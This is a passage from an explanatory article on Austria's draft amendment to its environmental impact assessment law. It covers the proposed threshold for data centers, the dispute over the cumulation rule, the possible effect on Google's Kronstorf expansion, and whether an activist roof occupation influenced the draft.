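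The more technical dispute is about cumulation, the rule that the authorities must consider neighbouring projects of the same type together. Under the current Act, a project below the threshold needs an individual check if it and similar projects nearby together exceed the threshold. Projects smaller than a quarter of the threshold are exempt. GLOBAL 2000 and the Greens both say the draft would abolish the cumulation rule.

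The cumulation rule could matter in Leopoldsdorf, for example. The American company CloudHQ plans a 200-megawatt data center there in three buildings, and a second developer wants to build a few hundred metres away, according to Die Grünen's *Grüne/Zorba anlässlich von Rechenzentrum in Leopoldsdorf* (2026). If the second center had 60 megawatts and the threshold were 100 megawatts, the authority would have to consider the two together under the present rule. Without that rule, the second center would need no check outside a protected area.

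The Greens also fear that companies could split a large project into stages to stay below the threshold. This would be harder than they suggest, at least under the current Act, which defines a project as including all measures that belong together in space and purpose. Even without the cumulation rule, several halls built by one company on one site would normally count as one project. Removing the rule would matter most where different companies build next to each other.

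The change may also conflict with EU law. The Commission has been pursuing infringement proceedings against Austria since 2025, partly over its handling of cumulation. In March the ministry promised a solution that complied with EU law, but the Greens' environment spokesman, Lukas Hammer, called the September version "legally highly questionable" in Die Grünen's *Hammer/Grüne zu UVP-Novelle* (2026). The Court of Justice's case law on combined effects supports his concern, although the ministry could argue that its new procedure addresses these effects in another way.

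GLOBAL 2000 also objects that citizens could lose their right to take part while a procedure is running, and that regional environmental organisations could no longer participate in procedures in neighbouring states. The second change could matter in Kronstorf, because the Enns forms the border with Lower Austria nearby. GLOBAL 2000 wants the government to speed up procedures by giving the authorities more staff.

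According to the Greens, parts of the government would prefer no EIA requirement for data centers at all. They used a parliamentary debate on 18 November to attack State Secretary Elisabeth Zehetner, who they said had called such a requirement the "wrong way", citing Europe's independence in AI. They also said that the federal economy minister would like to delete the new entry and restrict the rights of citizens' initiatives. Both accounts come from a text by a political opponent, Die Grünen's *Zorba/Grüne zu Rechenzentren* (2026).

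Zorba replied that a Google data center does not make Europe more independent, because American law applies to its operator wherever the building stands. He did not oppose data centers in general, having once worked in them. Besides the lower threshold, the Greens want a national plan that gives priority to European providers, domestic electricity and land already built on.

### Whether the draft would cover the expansion

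The expansion would be large enough to qualify, since it would add about 350 megawatts to the first phase, three and a half times the proposed threshold. Even if the authorities considered the two new halls separately, both would exceed the threshold if the power were spread evenly over their area, with about 220 megawatts in the larger hall and 130 in the smaller. But if the new halls were only as densely equipped as the first, the smaller would need just under 90 megawatts and would fall below the threshold on its own.

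The wording could still cause a dispute because the new rule is meant for new data centers, and Google could argue that it is extending an existing one. The current Act generally requires an EIA for an extension that alone adds as much capacity as the threshold, but Schamschula recommends a separate clause for extensions of 10 megawatts or more to prevent companies from growing in small steps.

Timing is the larger obstacle, because Volo zwei applied for the two halls in July 2026, before the draft law existed. Earlier amendments to the EIA Act have often exempted projects whose permit procedures had already begun. If the draft law does the same, its new threshold will not apply to the expansion.

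If parliament leaves out such an exemption, the 2020 ruling might no longer exempt Google's expansion. A final ruling generally binds the authorities only as long as the relevant law and facts stay the same, and a new entry for data centers would change the law. The outcome could then depend on whether the amendment takes effect before the expansion has its permits. MeinBezirk reported in November that the expansion remained exempt under the 2020 ruling, which was correct under the law at the time.

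The consultation ended on 1 November, and by 10 November the government had not adopted a bill. On 18 November the Greens still described the amendment as a plan. The cabinet has to approve it before it goes to parliament, where the governing ÖVP, SPÖ and NEOS have a majority, so the Greens cannot lower the threshold without support from the coalition. The permits for the expansion are expected during 2027, and the amendment could still become law before they are issued.

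The draft law would hardly affect the first phase, which already has its permits. Neither the draft nor the Greens' alternative includes the activists' main demand, a halt to construction of that phase.

### Whether the roof protest made a difference

The draft law appeared three weeks after the occupation, but no known report credits the activists with it. *Umweltprüfung für Mega-Rechenzentren* (Glösel, 2026) linked it to the Kronstorf dispute in general. The article appeared in Kontrast, an online magazine published by the SPÖ's parliamentary group, which had an interest in presenting the government as responsive.

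Her explanation is still plausible. The ministry had no plans for a data center entry in March but proposed one in September. Kronstorf was the most prominent case between those months, though the plans for Leopoldsdorf probably added to the pressure.

Most of that pressure came before 30 August. ÖKOBÜRO's study was complete by 15 July. On 17 July, the day of the first large rally in Kronstorf, the Greens announced a motion for an EIA requirement and urged Totschnig to include it in the coming amendment (Die Grünen, *Grüne/Hammer zu Google-Rechenzentrum Kronstorf*, 2026). They repeated the demand on 20 August. A ministry also needs time to write and coordinate a draft of this kind, so work on the new entry had probably begun before the roof protest.

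The occupation may have helped keep Kronstorf in the news during those three weeks, as Eisler, the group's spokesman, had wanted. It may also have brought some people to the march in Linz, though the marchers did not adopt the demand for a halt.
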